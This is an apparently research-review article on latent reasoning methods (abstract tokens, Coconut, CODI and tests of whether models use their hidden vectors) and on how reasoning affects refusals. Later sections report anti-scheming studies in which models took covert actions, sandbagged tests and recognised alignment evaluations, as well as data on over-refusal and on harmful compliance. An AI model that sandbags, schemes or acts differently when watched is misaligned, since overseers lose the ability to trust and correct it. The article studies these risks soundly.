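| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 (118) | 50.4 (229) | 49.0 (149) |
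| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0 (173) | 55.9 (251) | 53.7 (174) |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8 (144) | 60.8 (225) | 58.8 (171) |

HotpotQA consists of questions that require combining several facts, and its score measures word overlap with a short reference answer. AlpacaEval is the only open-ended test of the three.

With the full training, abstract tokens scored 1.8 points lower than written chains on MATH-500 and 2.4 points higher on AlpacaEval. Neither gap is much larger than chance would produce with 500 problems or 805 prompts. Ramji and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro, and the pattern across models is more informative. Abstract tokens scored higher on AlpacaEval for all four models, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, and lower on MATH-500 for three of the four, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.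 Overall, the two kinds of reasoning performed about equally well.

The headline saving of "up to 11.6×" fewer reasoning tokens comes from dividing 1,671 by 144. Both are token counts for the whole output, not just the reasoning.

For open-ended tasks, the table lacks an important control, a model trained with the same reinforcement learning but no intermediate variable. After the warm-up, the model with abstract tokens scored only one point higher on AlpacaEval than the one fine-tuned without chains. Reinforcement learning then added 4.9 points with abstract tokens and 1.4 with written chains. Because this training also updated the responses, some of the 4.9 points might have appeared without abstract tokens. The controls in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments similarly improved a great deal without thinking. The experiment is good evidence that abstract tokens can replace a written chain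 in chat, but weaker evidence that chat responses need either one.

### Pause tokens, cold starts and vanishing steps

Pause tokens were the least successful substitute. Ramji and colleagues inserted 128 of them before each response and fine-tuned the model to use them. It scored below the untrained model on every benchmark, and the other three models did too. This fits the theoretical expectation that fixed filler allows more parallel computation but adds no serial steps. However, the responses also differed greatly in length, which complicates the comparison. Excluding the pause tokens, the fine-tuned model wrote about 14 tokens per response on MATH-500 and 84 on AlpacaEval, whereas the untrained model wrote 1,205 and 322. The fine-tuned model had lost the chance to reason within its response, and its chat replies were probably too short.

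Pause tokens may also need to appear earlier in training. Hao and colleagues report that a previous study improved performance on a variety of tasks by inserting pause tokens at random into pretraining text, whereas Ramji and colleagues added them only during fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning without the warm-up also failed, with the model scoring slightly below its untrained version on all three benchmarks. Rewards for good responses were apparently not enough to teach the model how to use random symbols. Adding more abstract tokens to the vocabulary did not help, and the researchers suggest that far more training might be needed to make up for the missing warm-up.

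Stepwise internalisation came much closer. It starts with a model that writes chains and removes their steps a few at a time, retraining after each removal, until the model answers directly. This took 22 rounds of training. For Qwen3-8B, the result was almost level with abstract tokens after the warm-up: 0.6 points higher on MATH-500, 0.6 lower on AlpacaEval and 1.0 lower on HotpotQA. For Qwen3-4B, it trailed by 1.6 to 2.9 points. It did not receive the final round of reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of its deficit against the finished method would remain if it had. A model can evidently absorb much of what written chains teach into its weights and use it without generating intermediate tokens.

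### Does the sequence of tokens matter?

If abstract tokens work only as placeholders, changing their order should make no difference. Ramji and colleagues let Qwen3-8B write its reasoning, shuffled it, and had the model respond to the shuffled version. They shuffled written chains line by line and abstract chains token by token.

| Benchmark | Written chain: original / shuffled | Abstract tokens: original / shuffled |
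|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6 / 81.6 | 90.6 / 82.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 58.4 / 50.4 | 60.3 / 54.3 |
| HotpotQA | 58.1 / 47.6 | 57.9 / 49.2 |

Order clearly matters for both. Before reinforcement learning, shuffling abstract tokens lowered scores by only 3.7 to 5.3 points, so the later training made the model more sensitive to their order. Ramji and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the model learned to combine tokens into meaningful sequences. A simpler possible explanation is that a shuffled sequence looks unlike anything from training, and unfamiliar input can harm a response even if the original order carried no information about the prompt. A better test, which the paper does not report, would replace the tokens with an unshuffled sequence that the model had written for a different prompt.

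Cutting the reasoning off after 32 tokens also lowered scores. On MATH-500, abstract reasoning fell from 90.8 to 84.6 and written reasoning from 92.6 to 80.9. The limit removes a much larger share of a written chain, which may be more than a thousand tokens long, than of an abstract one, which has at most 128. On AlpacaEval, abstract reasoning lost 5.1 points and written reasoning 5.0, so the later abstract tokens seem to contribute something even in chat.

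The researchers also varied the size of the vocabulary from 1 to 512 tokens. Scores generally rose as the vocabulary grew to 64 tokens, then levelled off or declined slightly. After the warm-up, the model used a few tokens more than the rest and barely used some others. During reinforcement learning, one token, named F, became far more common than the others, while some of the rare ones began to appear more often. Word frequencies in human languages are similarly uneven, and the researchers take the similarity as a sign of a learned "reasoning language". But a model that had only learned to repeat a few tokens would also produce uneven frequencies. No one has yet worked out what F or any other token means.

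### Where the reasoning happens

A model can still reason in its response even with a cap on its abstract tokens. This matters most on AIME'25, a set of hard competition problems.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME'25 accuracy | Tokens | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without chains | 18.9 | 2,745 | 39.4 | 499 |
| Written chains, then reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 9,343 | 51.5 | 1,382 |
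| Abstract tokens, both stages | 24.4 | 3,438 | 50.5 | 174 |

At most 128 of the 3,438 tokens on AIME could be abstract. The rest, at least 96% of the output, were ordinary text in the response and probably contained much of the reasoning. The result is therefore little evidence of whether abstract tokens can replace written ones on hard problems. The abstract tokens may have helped the model choose an approach, which it then worked through in ordinary text.

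GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is better evidence. The model came within a point of written reasoning while averaging 174 tokens in all, which left little room for a long argument in the response. The same applies to MATH-500. In one example, the model had to count the five-digit numbers that are divisible by 5 and have digits adding up to 20. After its abstract tokens, it wrote a single sentence with the correct answer, 1,116. The model with written chains split the problem into two cases and worked through several binomial coefficients to reach the same answer.

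In open-ended writing, reasoning in words and reasoning in abstract tokens can lead to noticeably different responses. One user had forgotten a friend's birthday and wanted an apology text that was heartfelt "but not overly dramatic". The model that reasoned in words first listed what an apology should do, such as acknowledging the friend's feelings, explaining briefly and offering to make amends, and then did all of these in well over 200 words. The model with abstract tokens wrote about 135 words, with a plain apology and an offer of a meal, which suits the request better. Ramji and colleagues chose this example themselves, but it suggests that a written plan could hurt a response by encouraging the model to include everything on its list.

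The method's main practical limit is still that its warm-up needs written chains. Reinforcement learning alone failed, which suggests that skipping them is difficult.

### Continuous thoughts: Coconut and CODI

Continuous thoughts remove symbols altogether. Coconut, a 2024 system by Hao and colleagues, gradually replaces written steps with hidden vectors. They tested it with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the maths problems in GSM8K and a set of logic puzzles called ProsQA. A ProsQA puzzle lists invented facts such as "Every sterpus is a zumpus" and "Eva is a sterpus", then asks which of two categories Eva belongs to. To answer, the model has to find a chain of facts that links Eva to one of the categories.

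The researchers also trained controls in which pause tokens, or nothing at all, replaced the written steps on the same schedule.

| What GPT-2 learned from | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chains | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Answers only, with pause tokens | 16.4 | 75.9 |
| Vectors gradually replacing written steps (Coconut) | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Vectors from the start, no written steps | 14.4 | 76.1 |
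| Pause tokens gradually replacing written steps | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Nothing replacing the written steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |

On GSM8K, Coconut's hidden vectors recovered about two thirds of the benefit of written chains of thought and scored ten points higher than pause tokens trained on the same schedule. On ProsQA, Coconut beat written chains by almost 20 points, but pause tokens did nearly as well, and so did removing the written steps without replacing them, so the gain there came from the training schedule rather than the vectors. When training included no written steps for the vectors to replace, they gave no benefit on either task.

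Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspected that gradual replacement makes a model forget what it learned at earlier stages. Their method trains one network on two tasks at once. As the teacher, the network sees a question with its written chain and learns to produce the chain and the answer. As the student, it generates six continuous thoughts and then the answer. A third part of the training objective pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's:

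$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}} \right|$$

M is the number of layers, and $h^l$ is the activation in layer l at the colon in "The answer is:". By then the teacher has read the whole chain, so its activation there should reflect the reasoning. The student has to reach a similar activation with only six vectors. Shen and colleagues left the last step out of each written chain because it states the answer, which the teacher could simply have copied.

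With GPT-2, CODI nearly matched written chains on GSM8K, scoring 43.7% compared with 44.1%, and ran about 2.7 times as fast. Answers alone scored 19.1%. With the larger Llama-3.2-1B, CODI fell six points short of written chains, scoring 55.6% compared with 61.6%, while answers alone scored 30.9%. The written chains were also unusually compact, consisting only of expressions such as "10 ÷ 5 = 2", which six vectors may hold more easily than a plan for a letter.

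Later work still treats lost accuracy as the main problem. In *ReGuLaR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that vectors stray from useful reasoning because nothing guides them. Their method converts written chains into images and guides the vectors with a vision model's representation of each image, so it also needs written chains for training.

### Removing and corrupting the vectors

High accuracy does not show that a model reasons with its vectors, since it might answer from the question alone. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods. Coconut and CODI use weak supervision, meaning that the training targets apply only to what follows the vectors. SIM-CoT and CoLaR use strong supervision, which gives the vectors their own targets. SIM-CoT builds on CODI and trains each vector so that a decoder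 can recover the matching written step. CoLaR trains each vector to match the average of several consecutive word embeddings from the written chain of thought.

The researchers added random noise about 100 times as large as the vectors themselves before the model answered. For written chains, they added it to the token just before the answer. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Method | Supervision | GSM8K, clean / noisy | ProsQA, clean / noisy |
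|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 37.0 / 20.6 | 99.4 / 99.4 |
| CODI | Weak | 55.6 / 27.5 | 100.0 / 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 56.0 / 10.1 | 100.0 / 97.6 |
| CoLaR | Strong | 25.2 / 3.3 | 98.2 / 60.9 |
| Written chain | – | 61.7 / 0.03 | 90.6 / 0.4 |

On ProsQA, ruining the vectors made almost no difference except with CoLaR. On GSM8K, it lowered every method's accuracy, and the strongly supervised methods lost the largest share. Cui and colleagues conclude that weak supervision lets a model take shortcuts from question to answer. But strong supervision does not guarantee good results, since CoLaR relied on its vectors the most and had the lowest accuracy on GSM8K.

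The last row of the table exaggerates how much models rely on written chains. ProsQA offers two choices, so a model that had only lost its reasoning would still be right about half the time. An accuracy of 0.4% means the model could no longer produce a sensible answer, because noise that strong can break a model as well as remove information.

Leaving the vectors out is a milder intervention. Cui and colleagues found that CODI with Llama still solved about 30% of GSM8K problems without them. They treat this as a sign of shortcuts, but Shen and colleagues got roughly the same score by training the same Llama model on answers alone. The vectors therefore appear to account for the other 25 points of CODI's accuracy, which is most of its gain over answer-only training.

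In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) also removed the vectors. They used GPT-2 and included a control with pause tokens in place of vectors.

| Model | Logic puzzles, with / without | Arithmetic, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 / 97.8 | 35.7 / 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 / 80.0 | 41.8 / 25.6 |
| Pause tokens on Coconut's schedule | 95.4 / 95.6 | 26.4 / 21.4 |
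| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0 / 91.8 | 30.8 / 39.1 |

The two tasks differ in the same way as in the noise test. The model in the last row was occasionally trained on examples from other stages, including ones with more written steps. It did better at arithmetic without its vectors, perhaps because it then wrote out the steps in words. Cui and colleagues found that a version of Coconut with similar training wrote out steps when they gave it fewer vectors.

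A model that can answer without its vectors may still use them when they are present, because it may have more than one way to reach the answer. To check this, Aswal and colleagues gave the model a different problem, replaced some of its internal states with those from the original problem, and measured how far its output moved back towards its output on the original. A score of 1 means complete recovery and 0 means none. If the two outputs start 2.0 units apart and the replacement reduces the distance to 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.5/2.0 = 0.75. Replacing all the vectors together produced strong recovery for Coconut and CODI in arithmetic, even though the prompt still described the wrong problem, but no recovery in the logic puzzles.

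Aswal and colleagues then amplified the directions within each vector to which the answer was most sensitive. In the logic puzzles, strong amplification changed Coconut's answers far more often than equally strong changes in random directions, although removing the vectors had changed almost nothing. They conclude that a vector's influence is a matter of degree, and that asking whether a model "uses" its vectors is too crude.

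### Swapping in another problem's vectors

*CALR* (2026) shows why removal alone can mislead. It tested a system that compresses images of written reasoning into continuous vectors. Removing the vectors cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but accuracy was still 0.42 with vectors from a different problem and 0.43 with constant vectors. The model needed something in those positions before it could answer, but it didn't need information about the problem there, so the drop after removal doesn't prove that it reasons with the vectors.

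Other systems give similar results. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) examined four models that generate hidden vectors while answering questions about images. For each model, at least one uninformative replacement for the vectors left accuracy about the same. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) concludes that disturbing Coconut's vectors has little effect and that the vectors tend to pick up superficial correlations. This conclusion fits Coconut's results on logic puzzles better than its results on arithmetic.

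In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the vectors are compressed but faithful encodings of reasoning steps. They trained a linear map from a model's vectors to the hidden states of an equivalent model reasoning in words, and it recovered those states well. Small, targeted edits to early vectors changed 21.5% to 24.1% of final answers.

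Their other interventions fit this view less well. Removing every vector changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting a full set of vectors from one problem to another changed 2.5%, whereas transplanting a written chain changed 95%. Chang and colleagues emphasise that the transplanted vectors shifted the model towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written chains. But if the vectors faithfully recorded the reasoning, transplanting them should change far more than 2.5% of answers. The targeted edits steered the vectors towards a known answer, which shows that the vectors can influence the output, but not that they normally hold the reasoning.

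### Is there a search inside the vectors?

A written step commits a model to one option, whereas a vector could in principle hold several. Hao and colleagues argued that Coconut uses this to search breadth-first, exploring all the options at one depth before going deeper. In one puzzle, they forced the model to continue in words after its first vector, and its most probable next step was "lempus", at 0.33. After the second vector, the most probable step was "rorpus", at 0.87, which lay on a different branch, so the model had evidently kept that branch open.

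Cui and colleagues tested the breadth-first search idea on GSM8K, using a version of Coconut they had improved by mixing in examples from earlier training stages. They ran some steps as vectors, had the model finish in words 100 times, and counted the different next steps it produced. The average was 18.8 after one vector step, compared with 3.7 after one written step, so vectors do keep more options open. But in a true breadth-first search the number would keep growing with depth. Here it peaked at 20.4 after two vector steps and fell to 15.8 after five.

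The extra options were also of limited use. After five vector steps, at least one of the 100 attempts was correct for 69% of problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 39%. With written steps, both figures were 44%. Cui and colleagues suggest that strong supervision prevents shortcuts but narrows the options. Their GPT-2 results support this, with CoLaR giving 3.2 different answers per problem and CODI 13.0. With Llama the order reversed, to 7.6 for CoLaR and 6.4 for CODI, so the trade-off may not be general.

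Aswal and colleagues found the same signs of search in the pause-token control, which passes no vectors from step to step. In arithmetic, they could also read correct intermediate results from the control's hidden states more often than from CODI's, although CODI was far more accurate. Readable traces of reasoning inside a network are therefore poor evidence that the reasoning happens there.

### Fewer tokens or readable reasoning

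Almost none of this work covers open-ended tasks. The tests of continuous thoughts above use arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions with short answers. AlpacaEval is the only benchmark in these experiments that required a model to write advice or a letter, and only the abstract-token method was tested on it. A small set of vectors might be enough to set the tone of a condolence letter, but this is a guess.

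Supporters of hidden reasoning stress its efficiency. Yu and colleagues argue that many words in a written chain serve grammar and continuity rather than the reasoning, and that each requires a full pass through the network. They accept that vectors lack "direct human legibility". Ramji and colleagues recommend abstract tokens for settings where people do not need to read the reasoning. They also see the tokens as a middle ground, since researchers can at least analyse a short visible sequence.

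Researchers concerned with oversight put more weight on what is lost when the written chain disappears. Aswal and colleagues warn that users, developers and auditors then have fewer ways to notice harmful or deceptive behaviour, and they name medical triage, legal assistance and autonomous agents as areas of particular risk. They cite a 2025 position paper by Tomek Korbak and others, whose title calls the ability to monitor chains of thought "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". They also worry about false reassurance, because an auditor who decodes a plausible calculation from a vector may be looking at something the model never used.

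Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that written chains are an imperfect safeguard. A chain can misrepresent why a model answered as it did, and some of its steps may have no effect on the answer. Still, an auditor can read a written chain and notice when it disagrees with the response, which isn't possible with a sequence like "F C AE F BB D".

Replacing readable reasoning with abstract tokens also shortens the output less in chat than in maths. For Qwen3-8B, the reduction was 55% on AlpacaEval, compared with 91% on MATH-500. Chat also has no answer key to catch wrong responses. A written principle could be a compromise because it takes only a few tokens and anyone can read it, but nobody has yet compared principles with abstract tokens in the same model.

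## Safety studies: whether reasoning over rules changes what a model refuses

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol would kill a cat. The question could come from an owner whose cat has just swallowed a tablet, or from someone who wants to poison a neighbour's cat. The model can fail by helping the poisoner (harmful compliance) or by turning the owner away (over-refusal). A fair test has to measure both failures, because a model can avoid the first by refusing everything and the second by refusing nothing.

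Thinking first ought to help with requests like this, because the model could consider who is likely to be asking and recall the rule that applies before it responds. In these studies, z is a written chain of thought that often mentions rules people wrote, unlike the principles that STaPLe's models discovered themselves.

### From labels to recalled rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) showed how to train a model with a short list of written principles. The model criticised and revised its own responses according to the principles, then learned from comparisons in which a model used them to pick the better of two responses. People wrote the list but did not label any responses as harmful. The researchers wanted to be able to change the assistant's behaviour without collecting new labels, and to make the rules behind it easier to inspect. They also wanted the assistant to explain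 its objections to harmful requests instead of being evasive.

The finished model did not read the constitution when it responded. The principles reached it only through the revisions and comparisons they had influenced. OpenAI, in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), argues that a model trained this way has to work out the rules from examples, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundaries poorly drawn. OpenAI's alternative teaches the rules directly:

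1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the safety rules for the relevant type of request into the prompt, and have the model reason about them and respond.
3. Filter out poor outputs with a reward model that can read the rules. Delete the rules from the remaining prompts, and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and responses.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model for the scores.

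For the paracetamol question, the reasoning in step 2 might note that the rules (invented here for illustration) allow emergency advice about poisoning but forbid helping someone harm an animal. In step 3 the rules are no longer in the prompt, so the model can predict that reasoning only if it has learned them. At run time it recalls the rules from its weights, writes them into z and applies them. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums up the method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought".

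OpenAI found that o1, a model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing malicious requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and at answering harmless ones from XSTest. OpenAI also reports that the training carried over to situations unlike those in the training data. However, o1 differed from the other models in many ways besides its safety training, so this comparison cannot show how much of its advantage came from reasoning over rules.

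In open-model versions of the method, the teacher that writes the reasoning is often a different model from the student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compares several teachers and finds that larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts. The student therefore depends on how well its teacher applies the rules.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the method excellent for the narrow task of getting a model to follow a written content policy. He worries about cases where the rules are incomplete or the model has aims of its own. He compares the method to telling someone to slow down and consult the regulations, which works if the person broadly agrees with you about what is right and the regulations express it precisely. Otherwise, he argues, more reasoning only helps the model do the wrong thing. He also notes that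 the attacks in OpenAI's tests were mostly designed for models that do not reason about rules, so attacks designed for o1 might succeed more often.

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish guidance that gives reasons as well as rules. Anthropic (January 2026), in "Claude's new constitution", replaced separate principles with explanations of why its Claude models should behave in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI (October 2026), in "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI", groups its guidance under five values because it expects capable models to need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. A model that understood why it should not give advice on poisoning might see that the reason does not apply to a frightened pet owner. These documents set policy, though,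 and are not evidence that explaining a rule improves refusals.

### Covert actions before and after training

OpenAI also tried deliberative alignment on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI collaborated with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for this behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* uses covert actions as a measurable proxy for scheming, and defines them as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting.

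*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that o3's rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13.0% to 0.4% after deliberative alignment training. This comparison is cleaner than the one between o1 and GPT-4o because it uses the same model before and after training. It still doesn't separate the effect of reasoning about rules at run time from the effects of everything else the training changed in the weights.

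Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) emphasises that the training reduced covert actions but did not eliminate them. The models also became better at recognising the evaluations as tests of their alignment. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, its rate of covert actions in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%.

The researchers later posted a section they had cut from an earlier draft of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming*. One evaluation tested for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. After the anti-scheming training, o4-mini sandbagged in none of 600 attempts. After further training to improve its abilities, it did so in 14 of 600, and none of those 14 chains of thought cited the anti-scheming rules. The researchers found more reasoning about how the test would be graded. This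 suggests that the anti-scheming training works partly by getting the model to recall the rules. But 14 cases are few, and a model already inclined to do badly might not bring up the rules. The researchers cut the section because they had not had time to validate it properly.

### Predicting refusal from the first token

A model could effectively settle on its response before writing at length about rules. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for signs of this in four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, many of which look suspicious. Four classifiers that did not see the reasoning judged whether each final response was a refusal.

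For their first test, the researchers recorded each model's final-layer activations at the first token of its reasoning. They then trained a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the final response will be a refusal. They tested the probe only on prompts it had not been trained on.

The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random prompt the model went on to refuse than to a random prompt it went on to answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On yes-or-no predictions, the probe's accuracy, averaged over refusals and compliances, was 76% to 88%.

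The first token alone predicted refusal poorly. A control probe that saw only that token had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60 on the combined set of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 0.90 to 0.97 for the main probe. The researchers also placed probes along the prompt, where the signal was weak for most of its length and rose sharply near the end. Once these models have processed a request, their activations already predict well whether they will refuse it.

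Activations at the first token depend only on the prompt and that token, so if a model opens every chain with the same word, the probe must make the same prediction for every attempt at a given prompt. It can learn which prompts the model tends to refuse, but not which attempts at a borderline prompt will end in refusal. If a model refuses the paracetamol question in half of its attempts, the probe will be right on half of them. For such prompts, the outcome depends on what the model generates after the first token.

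### Cutting the reasoning short

Ri and colleagues' second test looks at what happens later in the chain. For each prompt, they generated eight chains of thought and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut they generated eight final responses. If a share q of the eight are refusals, the variation is

$$4q(1-q)$$

Variation is measured as 4p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the eight responses that refuse. It is 0 if all eight refuse or all eight comply, about 0.44 if seven refuse, and 1 if they split evenly. If a coin flip decided each response, the average would be 0.875. All four models averaged below 0.2 with only the first 20% of the chain of thought, and the variation shrank further as the researchers kept more of it.

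The responses to a given opening thus nearly always agree with each other. The decision could still change as the chain gets longer, because if all eight responses complied after 20% of a chain and all eight refused after the whole of it, the variation would be 0 both times. The overall rates did change somewhat as the researchers allowed more thinking. Most of the models tended to comply with more requests, both harmful and harmless, after longer portions of the chain, whereas GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

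The third test examines individual sentences. Chains of thought about risky requests sometimes change direction, as in "This could help someone poison an animal", followed by "But she may be asking because her cat has swallowed a tablet". Three language models from different companies labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Wherever the chain changed sides, the researchers cut it just before and just after the change and generated 100 final responses from each point. The effect of the change is

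$$\Delta = s\,(q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}})$$

where q is the share of refusals, and s is +1 for a turn towards refusal and −1 for a turn towards compliance. If the model refuses 60% of the time before the sentence about the swallowed tablet and 10% afterwards, then Δ = −(0.10 − 0.60) = 0.50. A positive value means that the response moved in the direction of the text.

Only 15% to 34% of the chains changed sides. Of these changes, 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the response. About three quarters came when the model was already giving the same kind of response at least 95% of the time. Ri and colleagues call the ineffective changes "performative".

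That label is a little too strong, since 100 responses on each side can miss a shift of several percentage points. A sentence can also matter by keeping a decision in place, which this test does not measure. Changes that had a significant effect moved the response in the expected direction 87% to 98% of the time. These models therefore do weigh a request in their reasoning and then act on the result, but not often.

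### How a fixed early decision can still depend on reasoning

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the chain of thought influences refusal. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought and five responses from each chain. An evaluator scored the responses from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

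They then compared how much the scores varied for a given prompt with how much they varied for a given chain. Suppose the model writes two chains about the paracetamol question, and all five responses after the first chain help the owner while all five after the second refuse. The scores then have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the prompt and 0 for each chain, so the choice of chain accounts for all the variation. In the experiment, fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation for a given chain was only 0.003.

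The two papers are compatible. The response is usually settled once a model has written its reasoning, or even the first fifth of it, but on some prompts the model reasons differently from one attempt to the next. In the paracetamol example, it might begin by considering an emergency 60% of the time and animal cruelty 40%. If it always helps after the first opening and always refuses after the second, its refusal rate is 40%. Training it to choose the first opening more often would lower that rate, even though nothing after the opening sentence affects the response. This is the same as the commitment explanation, with an opening sentence in place of a principle.

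Yamaguchi and colleagues found such openings in one of the distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They chose 32 prompts whose outcome depended strongly on the chain, cut each chain after every sentence, and had the model complete the reasoning and response ten times from each cut. In many cases the first sentence settled the outcome. Of two openings that meant nearly the same thing, one could lead to consistent refusal and the other to consistent compliance. The openings had broadly similar effects on a second model distilled from the same teacher. If the models had really considered the requests, phrasing would hardly have mattered so much. It seems more likely that both had learned from their teacher which openings go with which outcomes.

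GPT-OSS-20B settled its decisions more gradually over the chain on its own 32 selected prompts. OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment, whereas the distilled models had no documented safety training of their own. Learning to reason over rules may therefore make more of the chain matter to the decision. But the two models compared also differ in size, developer and training method, so this is only weak evidence.

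### Switching thinking on and off

If reasoning improves judgement, a model should refuse fewer harmless requests and comply with fewer harmful ones when its thinking is switched on. Ri and colleagues generated 32 responses per prompt with thinking and 32 without, and recorded whether the majority refused. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, thinking left the majority unchanged on 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the majority did change, one kind of error became less common and the other more common. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with thinking on, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. The results were largely the same when any shift in the refusal rate was counted, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

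In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found an effect in the same direction in four Qwen3 models. GPT-4.1 rated each response to a harmful request from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted responses rated 3 or higher as harmful.

| Model | Harmful responses, thinking off | Harmful responses, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |
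| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |

With thinking on, the models often focused on doing the task well, such as writing a detailed tutorial, and overlooked the reason to refuse. The researchers did not report over-refusal alongside these figures. Given Ri and colleagues' results, part of the rise may reflect a greater tendency to comply with all requests.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect depends on the model. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, they report that thinking made Qwen3 models less safe on harder prompts and GPT-OSS models safer. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), however, reports that alignment got worse as reasoning became deeper in Qwen3 and other kinds of model, including closed ones. A difference in safety training could explain the split between Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, because a model that has learned to recall rules while thinking will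 often find a reason to refuse, while one that has learned mostly to solve problems will try to solve whatever it is given. This explanation also fits their over-refusal rates, since GPT-OSS-20B refused 44.9% of Ri and colleagues' harmless prompts, compared with 6.0% for Qwen3-8B.

However, comparing a model's refusals with thinking on and off does not isolate the effect of reasoning. In Qwen3 models, switching thinking off leaves an empty space where the chain of thought would be. Yan and colleagues found components of Qwen3-4B that attend strongly to this space, and disabling them weakened refusal. The model had apparently learned to treat the missing chain as a cue.

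### Training on maths and the quality of the reasoning

Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned eight models on maths problems and then tested their responses to harmful requests. On average, the share of harmful responses rose by about 1 percentage point after training on each of two maths datasets and by 5.0 points after training on GSM8K, whose solutions involve several steps. To check whether reasoning was responsible, they built a control dataset with the same maths text in which the model only had to copy earlier information. Training on the control lowered the rate by 0.05 points, compared with a rise of 5.27 points for the version with reasoning.

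The kind of reasoning mattered more than its length. The researchers noticed several effort-saving habits, such as trying to confirm a first answer instead of checking it, relying on familiar options, and following only part of an instruction. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite maths solutions to include these habits, and made a control version of similar length without them.

Training on the version with the habits increased harmful responses in all eight models, by 15 points on average. Training on the control version made harmful responses rarer in five models, but the average still rose by about 2 points because Mixtral-8x7B got 29 points worse. Despite that exception, the results weigh against the idea that chains of thought are harmful simply because they are long. They also show that the content of reasoning about arithmetic can affect what a model later refuses, although none of the maths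 examples mention safety.

### Teaching a model to reason about safety

If ordinary thinking does little for safety, developers could train models to think about safety specifically. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first reported a correlation between safety reasoning and refusal in Qwen3-1.7B. On a set of harmful requests, 36.8% of the model's reasoning concerned safety when it refused, compared with 17.6% when it complied. On more complex harmful requests, the shares were 24.8% and 6.4%.

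They argue that complex requests need more safety reasoning. For a simplified model in which one harmful idea is mixed with k harmless ones, they prove that the number of safety-related steps needed to refuse grows at least in proportion to k. However, the correlation could also arise because a model that is about to refuse naturally writes more about safety. Ri and colleagues' results suggest that the inclination to refuse often comes before the safety reasoning.

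RAPO trains a model to begin its thinking with a separate paragraph about safety. A judge rewards the model for matching the paragraph's level of detail to the risk, refusing harmful requests, and helping with harmless ones. On one set of harmful prompts, RAPO cut a DeepSeek model's compliance from 68.7% to 5.6% while preserving its general abilities.

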